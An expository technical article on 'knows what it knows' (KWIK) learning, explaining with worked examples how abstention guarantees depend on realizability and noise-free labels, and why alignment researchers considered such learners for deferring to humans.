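# Realizability assumptions and the failure of abstention guarantees under misspecification

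## What a learner that may say "I don't know" promises

In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner is given inputs with their correct answers, called labels, and predicts the labels of new inputs. Most learners always answer, but some may abstain by outputting the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know", after which they usually receive the true label. Several of these learners come with a proof that every answer other than ⊥ is right, or right to within a margin that the designer sets. Most of the proofs assume realizability, which means that the function producing the true labels is one of the candidate functions the learner started with. Designers can seldom confirm this. When the assumption is false, the learner's answers look the same, but the proof no longer applies to them.

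*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) uses the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner knows that both exist but not who they are, and wants to predict for each group that turns up whether there will be a fight. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are three choices for the instigator and then two for the peacemaker, which makes six possible rules. These rules form the learner's hypothesis class, H, and each one is a hypothesis.

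Suppose Ann and Bob walk in together. Two hypotheses predict a fight (Ann or Bob instigates, and Cal keeps the peace), and the other four predict none. A cautious learner abstains, then observes the label "fight", which rules out those four. The remaining two, which agree with every label so far, form the version space. If Cal then comes in alone, both predict no fight, so the learner can answer. If Ann comes in alone, they disagree, so the learner abstains again.

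The true rule never conflicts with its own labels, so it stays in the version space. If every rule in the version space gives the same answer, that is the true rule's answer too. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) calls this the unanimity principle. Its motivating example is a user who asks a system how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is much better than a wrong number. The principle requires the model family to be well-specified, or realizable, but does not require new inputs to resemble the training inputs.

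Now suppose that Ann and Bob are both instigators and Cal is a peacemaker. No hypothesis in H has two instigators, so H is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the truth. Learning theorists treat such cases in the agnostic setting, which *Comparative Learning* (2022) describes as judging a learned model by comparing it with the best hypothesis in the class. Here, one best hypothesis is that Ann instigates and Cal keeps the peace (the same rule with Bob in Ann's place does equally well). It is wrong on one of the seven possible groups, Bob alone. If all seven groups are equally likely, an agnostic guarantee therefore offers an error rate not much above 1/7, or about 14%. A realizable guarantee would offer an error rate near zero, which no rule in H can achieve here.

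### The KWIK protocol

Li and colleagues gave the standard definition of a learner that may abstain but may not be wrong. They called the framework KWIK, for "knows what it knows".

1. The learner and the environment both know H and two numbers, ε and δ.
2. The environment picks a target function h* from H. It may pick the worst one for the learner.
3. The environment picks an input x, again as awkwardly as it likes, and shows it to the learner.
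4. The learner outputs a prediction ŷ or the symbol ⊥. A prediction must lie within ε of the true answer y = h*(x), that is, |ŷ − y| ≤ ε. One prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
5. After ⊥, the learner receives an observation of the answer. After a prediction it receives nothing. The run then goes back to step 3.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the learner must abstain at most B(ε, δ) times, however long the run lasts. B(ε, δ) is called the KWIK bound, and ideally it grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H. The observation in step 5 may be the exact answer, as in the bar example, or a noisy one, either a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability y or y plus a random error that averages zero.

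The simplest noisy case shows what the symbols do. There is one input, a biased coin, and the answer is its unknown probability of heads. The learner abstains for a while, sees one flip each time, and from then on outputs the share of heads. Li and colleagues give the bound

B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 50 × ln 40, about 184.4, so the learner needs 185 abstentions. After that it never abstains again, and its estimate is within 0.1 of the truth in at least 95% of runs. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number of abstentions to 738.

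The protocol's unusual features, adversarially chosen inputs and a label that arrives only after ⊥, come from reinforcement learning, where an agent's own choices determine which data it sees. Li and colleagues describe an agent that must find the cheapest path through a network. The cost of each edge is a fixed but unknown weighting of three known features. The top path costs 12 and the middle path 13. The agent starts with the middle path because it has the fewest edges, and a standard regression on the costs observed there can estimate the top path's cost at 14. The agent then keeps taking the middle path and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. A KWIK learner checks whether the costs already observed determine the new one. The features [0,1,1] are the difference between those of two observed edges, [1,1,1] at cost 3 and [1,0,0] at cost 1, so an edge with these features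 must cost 2 whatever the weights are. An edge on the top path has features [0,0,1], which no combination of the observed edges produces, so the learner abstains. The agent provisionally treats that unknown cost as zero, tries the top path and finds that it is the cheapest.

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner gets its labelled examples at the start, from a fixed distribution, and must then be accurate on new inputs from the same distribution. In mistake-bound learning, as in KWIK, the inputs may be adversarial, but the learner must answer every one, and the guarantee limits the number of wrong answers instead of the number of abstentions.

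Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to abstain many times. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider functions that are positive on exactly one string of n bits. A mistake-bound learner can answer "negative" until it is wrong once, which reveals the function. A KWIK learner cannot rule out that the next unseen string is the positive one, so in the worst case it abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times. For strings of 10 bits, that is 1,023 abstentions, compared with one mistake.

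*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to abstaining. KWIK, in a version that reveals the label every round, is the case where the penalty for a wrong answer is infinite. An infinite penalty makes sense only if some learner can avoid wrong answers altogether, which realizability ensures. The 2017 framework drops the realizability assumption, and its guarantees bound regret, the amount by which the learner's total penalty exceeds that of the best hypothesis.

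Li and colleagues state that their setting is realizable, but in their definition they write that the bound on abstentions should hold even if h* is not in H, "although, obviously, outputs need not be accurate in this case". Only the accuracy guarantee therefore depends on realizability. If the KWIK bound is 185 and the target lies outside H, then after at most 185 abstentions the learner must answer every further input, with no guarantee that any of those answers is accurate.

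The bar with two instigators shows how this happens. The learner abstains when Ann and Bob come in together, and sees a fight. It abstains again when Ann comes in alone, and sees another. The only remaining hypothesis is that Ann instigates and Cal keeps the peace. Then Bob comes in alone, the learner predicts "no fight", and there is one. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction made without abstaining. Under the KWIK protocol the learner receives no label after a prediction, so it will make the same error every time Bob comes in alone.

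Misspecification does not always lead to errors. Khani and colleagues tested unanimous prediction on GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions that a system has to translate into formal queries. Their model's assumptions were false there, and every answer it gave was still correct, but it recovered only 70% of the predicates (the building blocks of a query) and 59% of the complete queries. This result is encouraging, but it covers one data set and does not show how to tell beforehand which misspecified problems will turn out so well. Li and colleagues listed adapting KWIK to unrealizable targets as an open problem.

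### Why alignment researchers looked to KWIK

In 2016 the idea attracted researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight research problems. The first, inductive ambiguity identification, was how to build a system that detects when its training data leave the answer to a new case open, and that asks a human only when it has to. The paper retells an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it was sorting the pictures by brightness. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day.

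If a KWIK learner has both "the label depends on the type of tank" and "the label depends on the brightness" in its hypothesis class, it will find that they disagree on a bright picture of an American tank and output ⊥. A human would then supply the label. This works because the right idea was already in the class. A wiki page on *inductive ambiguity* describes what can happen when a system asks questions but takes for granted that the label depends on brightness. In that version the task is to recognise tanks, and the system asks about pictures of middling brightness. The user, who doesn't know what is going on, labels them "not tanks", and the system refines its wrong idea by concluding that a tank requires strong sunshine.

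Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that after a certain period a system makes "zero significant mistakes", because in some uses one mistake could be catastrophic. Ordinary statistical guarantees fall short of this in two ways. Many assume that the cases a system meets in use come from the same source as its training data, which would no longer hold if the Soviets started disguising their tanks after hearing about the classifier. Others tolerate a fixed rate of error. Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible labels, can ensure that the set contains the true one about 95% of the time, but the remaining 5% could include a catastrophic mistake. Taylor made the same criticism of PAC and online learning in the wiki page *Reliable prediction* (signed jessicat, 2016). KWIK seemed to avoid both problems because it allows arbitrary inputs, limits the number of questions to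 the human, and under its conditions permits no critical errors.

The shared formalism doesn't distinguish between two uses of ⊥. In the path-finding example, ⊥ sends the agent towards the unknown edge to learn its cost. The MIRI researchers wanted ⊥ to stop the system and bring in a person. For an agent whose actions can do lasting damage, choosing between these responses matters as much as detecting ignorance.

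Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear functions of a few variables. They also wrote that KWIK makes a "strong realizability assumption", since if the class contains no correct hypothesis, the right answer might not be among the plausible ones. These two problems make each other worse, because a designer who widens H until it plausibly contains the truth soon reaches classes with no known efficient algorithm.

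MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk by Taylor published in 2017, calls the realizability assumption one of the main problems with KWIK. Taylor argues that the assumption fails for any realistic learner because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head", so the universe will not be in the hypothesis class. The learner is a small part of the world it is trying to predict, and an exact model of that world would have to include the learner, its users and everything that affects them. Better data or longer training would not remove this size limit.

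The MIRI researchers wanted a procedure that would notice when none of its hypotheses fits and flag its own predictions as suspect. They knew of one attempt to relax the realizability assumption, Szita and Szepesvári's *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), but objected that even for linear hypotheses it might need a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions. They also raised the possibility of assuming only that the learner's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the truth some fixed share of its probability.

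Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the human, who may be costly or unavailable, and studies an agent that can decline to act when an input seems so unfamiliar that acting would risk an irreparable error. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its Bayesian uncertainty indicates that further optimization is risky. The paper proves that the agent's own optimizing policy will not trigger any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has done so. The proof uses a universal prior, which spreads its probability over an enormous range of possible worlds, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

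## How the promise depends on the true function being in the class

The learner in the bar example follows the five-step enumeration algorithm, which Li and colleagues give for any finite hypothesis class with noise-free labels. Balsubramani's *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) treats this algorithm as the central building block of KWIK learning.

1. Let V, the version space, be the whole class H.
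2. Take the next input x and compute h(x) for every hypothesis h in V.
3. If all these values are equal, output that value and go back to step 2.
4. If they are not all equal, output ⊥ and receive the label y.
5. Delete from V every hypothesis with h(x) ≠ y, then go back to step 2.

The guarantee combines a limit on abstentions with a promise of accuracy, and each has its own short proof.

The learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It outputs ⊥ only when at least two hypotheses in V give different values for x. The label y can match at most one of those values, so step 5 deletes at least one hypothesis. V starts with |H| hypotheses, and the learner cannot abstain once only one is left.

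The accuracy proof uses the same argument as the bar example. If the true function h* is in H and every label equals h*(x), then h* is in V at step 1 and step 5 never deletes it. So whenever all the functions in V agree on a value in step 3, that value is h*(x).

Only the accuracy proof uses realizability, which guarantees that h* is in V at the start. That proof also needs correct labels, since a wrong one could delete h*. The abstention limit follows from counting hypotheses, so it holds even if the labels are random. If the class has a single hypothesis, for example, the limit is zero and the learner answers every input, whether or not that hypothesis is correct.

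When the class contains the true function, the algorithm answers as many inputs as a safe learner can. If two hypotheses fit all the labels but differ on an input, either might be true, so, as Khani and colleagues point out, no learner could safely answer there. A narrower class leaves fewer such disagreements, so the algorithm answers more often. This makes narrow classes attractive, but the algorithm also answers more often when the class is too narrow to contain the true function.

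### A threshold learner and an interval

Suppose that x is the dose of a drug, in whole units from 1 to 100, and that the label is 1 if the dose helps the patient and 0 if it doesn't. Let H contain the 100 threshold rules

h_t(x) = 1 if x ≥ t, and 0 otherwise, for t = 1, 2, …, 100.

Using this class amounts to assuming that if a dose helps, every larger dose helps too.

If the drug helps from 50 units upwards, the true function is h₅₀, which is in the class. The first input is 49. The rules with t from 1 to 49 output 1 and the other 51 output 0, so the learner abstains, receives the label 0, and deletes the 49 rules that output 1. The next input is 50. Of the remaining rules, only h₅₀ outputs 1, so the learner abstains again, receives the label 1, and deletes the other 50. It has used two of its 99 permitted abstentions, and all its later answers are right.

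Now suppose the drug helps only from 50 to 80 units and is toxic above that. The labels at 49 and 50 are still 0 and 1, so the learner is again left with only h₅₀. Although every label it received was correct, it recommends every dose from 81 to 100, and it never corrects this because it gets no label when it makes a prediction.

The errors depend on the order of the inputs. If the first input is 90, the 90 rules with t ≤ 90 output 1 and the other ten output 0. The true label is 0, so the learner keeps only h₉₁ to h₁₀₀. All ten output 0 for every dose up to 90, so the learner now wrongly predicts that no dose from 50 to 80 helps. It abstains on some doses between 91 and 99 until it has seen enough labels there. It is also wrong at 100, even before it sees any labels, because every rule in H outputs 1 there.

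The best-in-class hypothesis is h₅₀, which is wrong on 20 of the 100 doses, while every other rule is wrong on more. A correct label at 90 eliminates it. If the learner then sees the doses from 91 to 99, it is left with h₁₀₀, which is wrong on 32 doses. When inputs arrive uniformly at random, the outcome depends on whether a dose from 50 to 80 (31 doses) or one from 81 to 99 (19 doses) comes up first. The learner therefore settles on h₅₀ with probability 31/50, or 62%, and on h₁₀₀ with probability 38%.

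The memorization algorithm, a cruder learner also from Li and colleagues, would avoid these errors. It abstains the first time it meets each input, stores the label, and repeats it whenever that input returns. Its accuracy depends only on each input always having the same label. However, it could abstain once for every possible input, which for a bar with 20 patrons means 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, abstentions. Enumeration over the 380 instigator–peacemaker pairs abstains at most 379 times because it infers labels it has never seen. If the true function is outside the class, any errors will be among those inferred labels.

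### Why the version space never runs empty

If H does not contain the target, a learner might be expected to eventually rule out every hypothesis and so discover the problem. Li and colleagues include this case in their account of enumeration. When no hypothesis is left, the version space is "exhausted", and the target cannot be in H.

With two possible labels, V never becomes empty. It starts with at least one member, and the algorithm deletes hypotheses only after a disagreement, when at least one member of V outputs 0 and at least one outputs 1. Whichever label the point has, the hypotheses that output it survive, so at least one remains. The proof requires no assumption about where the labels come from.

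The learner cannot detect the problem from its own record, however carefully it examines it. Any hypothesis h still in V at the end of a run agrees with every label the learner received, because step 5 would otherwise have deleted it. It also agrees with every prediction the learner made, because h was in V at the time and the learner predicts only when all of V agrees. So the learner would have exactly the same record of inputs, abstentions, labels and predictions if h were the true function. In the drug example, the runs with and without the toxic doses produce the same record.

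In MIRI's account of KWIK, ambiguity means not knowing which model in the class is correct. After the labels at 49 and 50, the drug learner has one model left, so by this measure it has no ambiguity.

A learner that also checks labels where its hypotheses agree can eliminate all of them. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* describes candidate elimination, an older version-space method, and remarks that its version space easily collapses to the empty set. In the section's example of predicting which articles a user will read, a single unexpected choice can empty the version space. For the drug, the labels at 49, 50 and 90 would eliminate every rule, because h₅₀ is the only one that fits the first two and it fails the third.

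When the true function is in the class, it makes no difference whether the learner sees the true label every round or only when it abstains. Balsubramani describes a variant of enumeration that reveals the label every round, and notes that this is consistent with the original version because the original makes no mistakes. Since every prediction is right, a label that arrives after a prediction matches what every function in V predicted and removes nothing from V. When the true function is outside the class, these extra labels matter because they can contradict V, though the learner sees the first such contradiction only after it has made a confident error. Later methods build on this by deliberately checking confident answers.

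Exhaustion can occur when there are three or more possible outputs. Suppose the bar owner distinguishes a quiet evening, an argument and a fight, and two hypotheses remain for tonight's group, one predicting an argument and the other a fight. The learner abstains, and the evening is quiet, which eliminates both hypotheses, leaving none.

Real-valued outputs leave still more room for this. Li and colleagues give an example in which the true function is either the distance from some unknown point, |x − c|, or a straight line. The labels f(2) = 2 and f(8) = 4 leave one candidate of each kind, |x − 4| and (x + 4)/3. At x = 1 these give 3 and 5/3, so the learner abstains. In their example the label is 3, which rules out the line. If the true function were √(2x), the labels at 2 and 8 would be the same, but the label at 1 would be √2, about 1.41. Neither candidate would fit, so the version space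 would be empty after three labels.

Their planar-distance algorithm can fail in a similar way. The hypotheses are distances from an unknown point in the plane, and each label places that point on a circle centered on the input. If two inputs 10 units apart have labels 1 and 2, the circles don't meet, so no point fits both labels.

Li and colleagues don't specify what a learner should output once it has ruled out every hypothesis in H. Abstaining from then on, the obvious choice, conflicts with their requirement that the limit on abstentions hold even when the target is outside H. A designer who wants the learner to stop and call a person would have to give up that requirement. Even then, the learner stops only if it happens to abstain on an input where every remaining hypothesis is wrong.

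### Linear prediction without noise

For some classes, the version space cannot become empty even though the outputs are real numbers. One example is the class of linear functions in the path-finding example, where the learner derived the cost of the edge [0,1,1] from the costs of [1,1,1] and [1,0,0].

The general method, for functions of n variables, stores each input on which the learner has abstained, together with its value. When a new input x arrives, the learner checks whether x lies in the linear span of the stored inputs, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them:

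x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_k x_k.

If so, it outputs the same weighted sum of the stored values:

f(x) = a₁f(x₁) + a₂f(x₂) + … + a_k f(x_k).

If not, it abstains and stores x with its value. For [0,1,1] the weights are 1 and −1, and the output is 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2.

The limit of n abstentions holds whatever the true function is, because each abstention adds an input that is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones, and there can be at most n such inputs in n dimensions. The accuracy of the answers depends on the step from the first equation to the second, which is valid for every linear function but not, in general, for other functions.

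In Li and colleagues' example the hidden weights are 1, 2 and 0. Suppose that an edge with both of the first two features also carries a surcharge of 4, so that the true cost is

f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂.

The product x₁x₂ is an interaction term, and no linear function of the three features can reproduce it. The edge [1,1,1] now costs 7 and [1,0,0] still costs 1, so the learner predicts 7 − 1 = 6 for [0,1,1]. That edge has x₂ but not x₁, so it carries no surcharge and its true cost is 2. The learner's error equals the surcharge, which is 4 here, and a surcharge of 400 would make it 400. A KWIK learner's predictions are supposed to be within ε of the truth, but this error does not depend on the designer's choice of ε.

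Suppose [0,0,1] comes next. The learner abstains, sees a cost of 0, and has now used all three of its abstentions. From then on it answers everything, with the weights 1, 6 and 0. It gets six of the eight possible feature combinations right, but on [0,1,0] and [0,1,1] it answers 6 when the truth is 2. The linear rule with the smallest worst-case error has weights 7/3, 10/3 and 0, and is never off by more than 4/3. The learner's worst error is 4, three times as large, because fitting the three stored costs exactly puts the whole surcharge into the second weight.

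If the features can take larger values, the error grows with them. An input of [0,10,10] is ten times the difference between the stored inputs [1,1,1] and [1,0,0], so the learner answers 60, while the true cost is 20.

The learner could not have discovered from its labels that the true function was not linear. It requests a value only when the new input is not a weighted sum of the stored ones, so some linear function fits the old values and any new one. Only a label inside the span could produce a contradiction, and there the learner predicts without requesting one. This helps show why Szita and Szepesvári call it a major limitation of standard KWIK that it covers only learners able to represent their environment without error.

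### Unanimous prediction on real questions

Khani and colleagues' system applies the same linear reasoning to language. It translates a question into a set of predicates, assuming that each word contributes a fixed set of predicates and that a question's predicates are the sum of its words' contributions. It can derive the translation of "area of Ohio" by taking the translation of "cities in Ohio", subtracting that of "cities in Iowa" and adding that of "area of Iowa". The contributions of "cities", "in" and "Iowa" cancel.

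The system answers a question only if all the mappings from words to predicates that fit the translated questions agree on it. There may be infinitely many such mappings, but the system doesn't have to list them, because Khani and colleagues prove that if two mappings chosen suitably at random agree on a question, then with probability 1 all of them do. To make this work, they also admit mappings with fractional counts of predicates, which have no meaning in themselves. These extra mappings can only add disagreement, so the system answers fewer questions, but every answer is still correct provided the true mapping is in the set.

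Khani and colleagues tested their unanimous system on artificial data, where the true mapping was in the class by construction. The system was always right when it answered, even when the training examples were chosen to mislead it. They compared it with a least-squares fit that abstained whenever its output was too far from a whole number. On some selections of the training data, the least-squares system gave wrong answers that the unanimous system avoided.

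GeoQuery, the set of geography questions on which the system made no errors despite false assumptions, took more preparation. The word "largest" means "longest" in "largest river" and "biggest" in "largest city", so no mapping that gives each word a fixed meaning is correct. A system that learned from "largest city", "city" and "river" would translate "largest river" as the biggest river, without abstaining. Khani and colleagues therefore mapped pairs of adjacent words instead of single words. They also let words contribute negative counts. One predicate appears in every question except those with a proper noun, and a negative count lets the proper noun cancel it. They made both changes after looking at where the class failed, and both bring it closer to containing the true mapping.

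They then fitted a mapping to the 600 training questions and removed every question that it did not fit exactly. That left data with no contradictions, as the method requires. But a question that no mapping fits may be a sign that the class is wrong, and the procedure treats it as noise.

The system recovered complete queries for roughly 165 of the 280 test questions, and all of them were correct. The best earlier system got 91.1% right, though Khani and colleagues caution that the figures are not quite comparable. With no errors in 165 answers, the true error rate on questions of the same kind could still be as high as about 1.8% at the 95% confidence level. The proof of 100% precision doesn't apply to a system whose assumptions are false, so that figure is the evidence to go on. It is good evidence for geography questions from the same source, but little evidence about questions phrased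 in ways that the data set doesn't include.

Khani and colleagues suggest using the system as a first filter that certifies some answers and passes the remaining questions to people. They also found a way to halve the labelling work. If the class contains the true function and a training question is a weighted sum of earlier ones, its translation adds nothing to what the system can answer, so nobody needs to write it. If the class doesn't contain the true function, the skipped translations are the only ones that could have contradicted the others. A system trained this way on GeoQuery would have found no misfitting questions to remove, however badly its assumptions suited the data.

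## How wrong labels remove the true hypothesis

The accuracy proof for enumeration needs correct labels as well as realizability, because a wrong label can remove the true function even when the class contains it. Real labels often contain random errors, called label noise. For example, a dose that helps most patients will fail in some, and people make mistakes when they record results. The amount of harm depends on whether the hypotheses allow for this noise.

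### When the hypotheses are probabilities

In the coin example, each hypothesis is a number p, the probability of heads. Tails does not contradict p = 0.9, because a coin with that bias lands tails one time in ten. No single flip rules out any value of p strictly between 0 and 1, so the learner averages the flips. The 185 abstentions for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from the true probability. After T independent flips, the chance that the share of heads is off by more than ε is at most

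2 · exp(−2Tε²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives the coin-learning bound. With T = 185 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2 · exp(−3.7) ≈ 0.049, just under δ.

The KWIK guarantee therefore still holds when the class models the noise, but it requires the label probabilities to be realizable. Each input must have one fixed probability, and each label must be an independent draw from it. Suppose a learner is estimating how often a dose of 60 units helps. The dose helps 70% of the first 185 patients, who come from one hospital, but only 40% of later patients, who are older. After the first 185 labels, the learner estimates a rate near 0.7 and never abstains again. Its error on the later patients is about 0.3, three times the permitted ε, and it receives no more labels that could reveal the error.

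Modelling the noise also requires more labels. Li and colleagues' input-partition algorithm runs a separate coin learner for each of k inputs, each with a failure probability of δ/k, so the total failure probability stays within δ. For 100 doses, each coin learner needs about 415 labels (50 × ln 4,000), so all 100 need 41,500. Enumeration over the threshold rules needs at most 99 labels. For linear functions of d variables, the number of abstentions rises from d without noise to the order of d³/ε⁴ with it. With three variables and ε = 0.1, it rises from three to 270,000, before constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues had no bound for the planar-distance class with noise, and they left open whether any general method can adapt a noise-free KWIK algorithm to noisy labels.

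The noisy union algorithm can reject a hypothesis without relying on any one label. Two sublearners each predict the probability that the label will be 1. If the predictions differ by more than ε, the algorithm abstains, observes the label and adds each sublearner's squared error to a running total. Suppose sublearner A predicts 0.9, sublearner B predicts 0.3, and the true probability is 0.9. A label of 0 adds 0.81 to A's total and only 0.09 to B's, so a single label can favor B. On average, though, each label adds 0.09 to A's total and 0.45 to B's. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm drops the sublearner with the larger total after 3,276 disagreements.

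This proof also assumes that one of the two sublearners is accurate. If both predict about 0.9 where the truth is 0.3, they agree, so the algorithm outputs about 0.9 instead of abstaining.

### When the hypotheses are fixed rules

The threshold rules for the drug are deterministic, so under h₅₀ a dose of 80 always has the label 1. Suppose that h₅₀ is the true rule, but each label is independently flipped with probability η. The class then contains the true rule but not the process that produces the labels. If η = 0.05, for example, a dose of 80 gets the label 1 with probability 0.95, and no rule in the class assigns that probability. In this sense, unmodelled noise is a kind of misspecification, even if the designer has chosen exactly the right rules.

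Enumeration deletes every rule that disagrees with a label, so the true rule survives a label only if that label is correct. It survives n labels with probability

(1 − η)ⁿ.

For η = 0.05 and n = 100, the true rule survives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. After 14 labels, it is more likely than not to have been eliminated. The table gives the chance of survival for other numbers of labels and flip rates.

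| Labels received | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 1% | Flip rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the drug learner that saw doses 49 and 50) | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 7 (100 thresholds, if each label halves the list) | 70% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 379 (the most that a bar with 20 patrons can require) | below 0.001% | 2% | 68% |

Losing the true rule makes a confident error possible, though not certain. Every rule that survives a wrong label agrees with it, so if the same input comes back, the learner gives the wrong answer without abstaining. The KWIK environment may choose inputs adversarially, so it can always repeat that input. With n labels and a flip rate of η, the run then fails with probability 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ. At a flip rate of 5%, this reaches 9.75% after two labels, which exceeds a δ of 0.05. For the guarantee to hold at that δ over all 99 abstentions that the threshold class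 allows, the flip rate could be at most about one label in 1,900.

### One flipped label at 80 units

Suppose the drug helps at doses of 50 units or more and the first input is 80. The correct label is 1, but the learner receives 0. It deletes the 80 rules with t ≤ 80, including the true one, and keeps h₈₁ to h₁₀₀. All 20 remaining rules output 0 for every dose up to 80, so the learner predicts 0 for these doses without abstaining, and is wrong on the 31 doses from 50 to 80.

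The learner still abstains on doses from 81 to 99. Even if every label it receives there is correct, those labels only narrow the choice to h₈₁. It never asks about doses from 50 to 80, so its record contains no label that would reveal the error, as with the toxic doses.

The farther the flipped label is from the true threshold, the more doses the learner's final rule gets wrong. If the flipped label had been at 49, the learner would have ended with h₄₉, which is wrong on one dose. If the first input is equally likely to be any dose from 1 to 99 and only its label is wrong, the final rule is wrong on about 25 doses on average.

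In the memorization algorithm, a wrong label affects only its own input. At a flip rate of 5%, the algorithm would store about five wrong labels for the 100 doses and make no other errors. However, it needs all 100 labels, and the chance that they are all correct is only 0.6%. Enumeration may finish after two labels, with a 90% chance that both are correct. It needs fewer labels because it infers more from each one, but this also means that one wrong label can make dozens of its answers wrong.

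### Agreement on an error, and emptiness

Now suppose the learner sees a label every round, even when it makes a prediction. After the flipped label at 80, a dose of 60 arrives. All 20 remaining rules output 0, but the correct label is 1, so strict elimination deletes them all.

A strict version space can therefore collapse in two ways. The surviving hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer, which the learner then gives too, or every hypothesis can be eliminated. An empty version space is at least a sign that something has gone wrong. But if there are only two possible labels and the learner sees a label only after abstaining, the version space never becomes empty, whether or not the labels are correct.

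When the learner gets a label every round, the set of remaining hypotheses usually becomes empty soon. If doses arrive uniformly at random and 5% of labels are wrong, each round has a 29.5% chance of bringing a correctly labeled dose between 50 and 80, so the average wait is at most three or four rounds.

The designer also can't tell from an empty version space whether the class lacks the target or a label is wrong. Li and colleagues infer that the target is outside the class, which is valid only if the labels are free of noise. For example, no threshold rule fits the labels 0 at 49, 1 at 50 and 0 at 90. They could come from the drug that is toxic above 80 units, or from one that helps at every dose from 50 upwards if the label at 90 were wrong. The designer needs a wider class for the first drug, but for the second the class is adequate and the learner should have ignored the label at 90.

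In *Weighing Hypotheses*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Laird identified this problem of telling errors due to noise from errors due to faulty hypotheses as one of two challenges in learning from noisy data a little at a time. The other was evaluating many hypotheses as the data come in. Asking about the dose of 90 again would help if wrong labels occur independently. At a flip rate of 5%, the chance of three wrong labels in a row is 0.0125%, so three zeros would point strongly to toxicity. Repetition wouldn't help if the error has a lasting cause, such as a mislabelled bottle that holds a weaker dose.

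### The same fault in earlier learners

Tom Mitchell developed version spaces around 1980, long before KWIK. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* mentions applications such as finding regularities in chemical mass spectroscopy, but notes that the method performs poorly on noisy data, which limits its practical use.

The chapter's running example shows how little noise this takes. The task is to predict whether a man named Aldo will enjoy his water sport on a given day, using six features such as the sky, the air temperature and the wind. Each hypothesis lists required values for some of the features and accepts any value for the rest. The learner sees four of the 96 possible days, three that Aldo enjoyed and a cold, rainy one that he didn't.

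If someone records the rainy day as enjoyable, only two hypotheses fit all four labels: that Aldo enjoys every day with a strong wind, and that he enjoys every day. Both predict "yes" for the 48 days with a strong wind, so a unanimous learner does too. If Aldo in fact enjoys only warm, sunny days with a strong wind, the learner is right about eight of those 48 days and wrong about 40.

Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* (1990) extends version spaces to handle a limited kind of error. Data have bounded inconsistency when any example that conflicts with the true concept would fit it after a small change to the example's description. The learner therefore keeps concepts that miss some examples by a small amount. Suppose that recorded doses may be off by up to 2 units. A label of 0 at 51 would no longer delete h₅₀, because the patient might really have received 49. A label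 of 0 at 80 would still delete it, because h₅₀ labels every dose from 78 to 82 as 1. The method thus tolerates wrong labels close to the threshold, which do the least harm, but a wrong label farther away can still delete the true hypothesis.

Active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people label, can have the same fault. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, described a learner that requests labels only for inputs in its region of uncertainty, where two hypotheses that fit all the labels so far disagree. Without noise, the true rule also fits the labels, so any hypothesis that fits them can differ from the true rule only inside this region. Its error is therefore at most α, the probability that a random input falls in the region.

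With the flipped label at 80, this limit no longer holds. The region of uncertainty becomes the doses from 81 to 99. If all doses are equally likely, α is 19%, but every surviving rule is wrong on at least 31% of doses. As the learner asks more questions, α falls to zero and the error stays at 31%.

Cohn and colleagues restricted their work to learning without noise, which was reasonable in one of their experiments. They trained a network to predict whether an electrical power system was secure under given loads. With 2,500 examples, choosing most of them from an approximate region of uncertainty reduced the network's error from 4.82% to 4.21%. The labels came from solving a set of equations, which is slow but doesn't produce random errors, whereas labels from doctors, customers or survey respondents may contain them.

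Researchers had already extended version spaces to noisy labels, using statistical margins to decide which hypotheses to keep, when Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues published *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*. The paper calls this approach brittle because a single mishap, such as a modelling failure or a computational approximation, might exclude the best hypothesis forever. Its own algorithm keeps no version space. It requests each label with a probability that may become small but never reaches zero, and gives rarely requested labels more weight, so a label requested with probability 0.1 counts as ten. In the drug example, this learner would keep receiving occasional labels between 50 and 80, and enough correct ones would outweigh the flipped label. The algorithm guarantees only an error rate close to that of the best hypothesis in the class, not that each answer is right.

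## Version spaces that tolerate errors, and the weaker promise they keep

Because version spaces are brittle, Beygelzimer and colleagues did not keep one. A more common approach keeps a version space but deletes a hypothesis only when it has made clearly more errors than the best one. Comparing error counts makes sense only if past inputs resemble future ones, so this approach assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and does not cover the adversarial inputs that KWIK allows.

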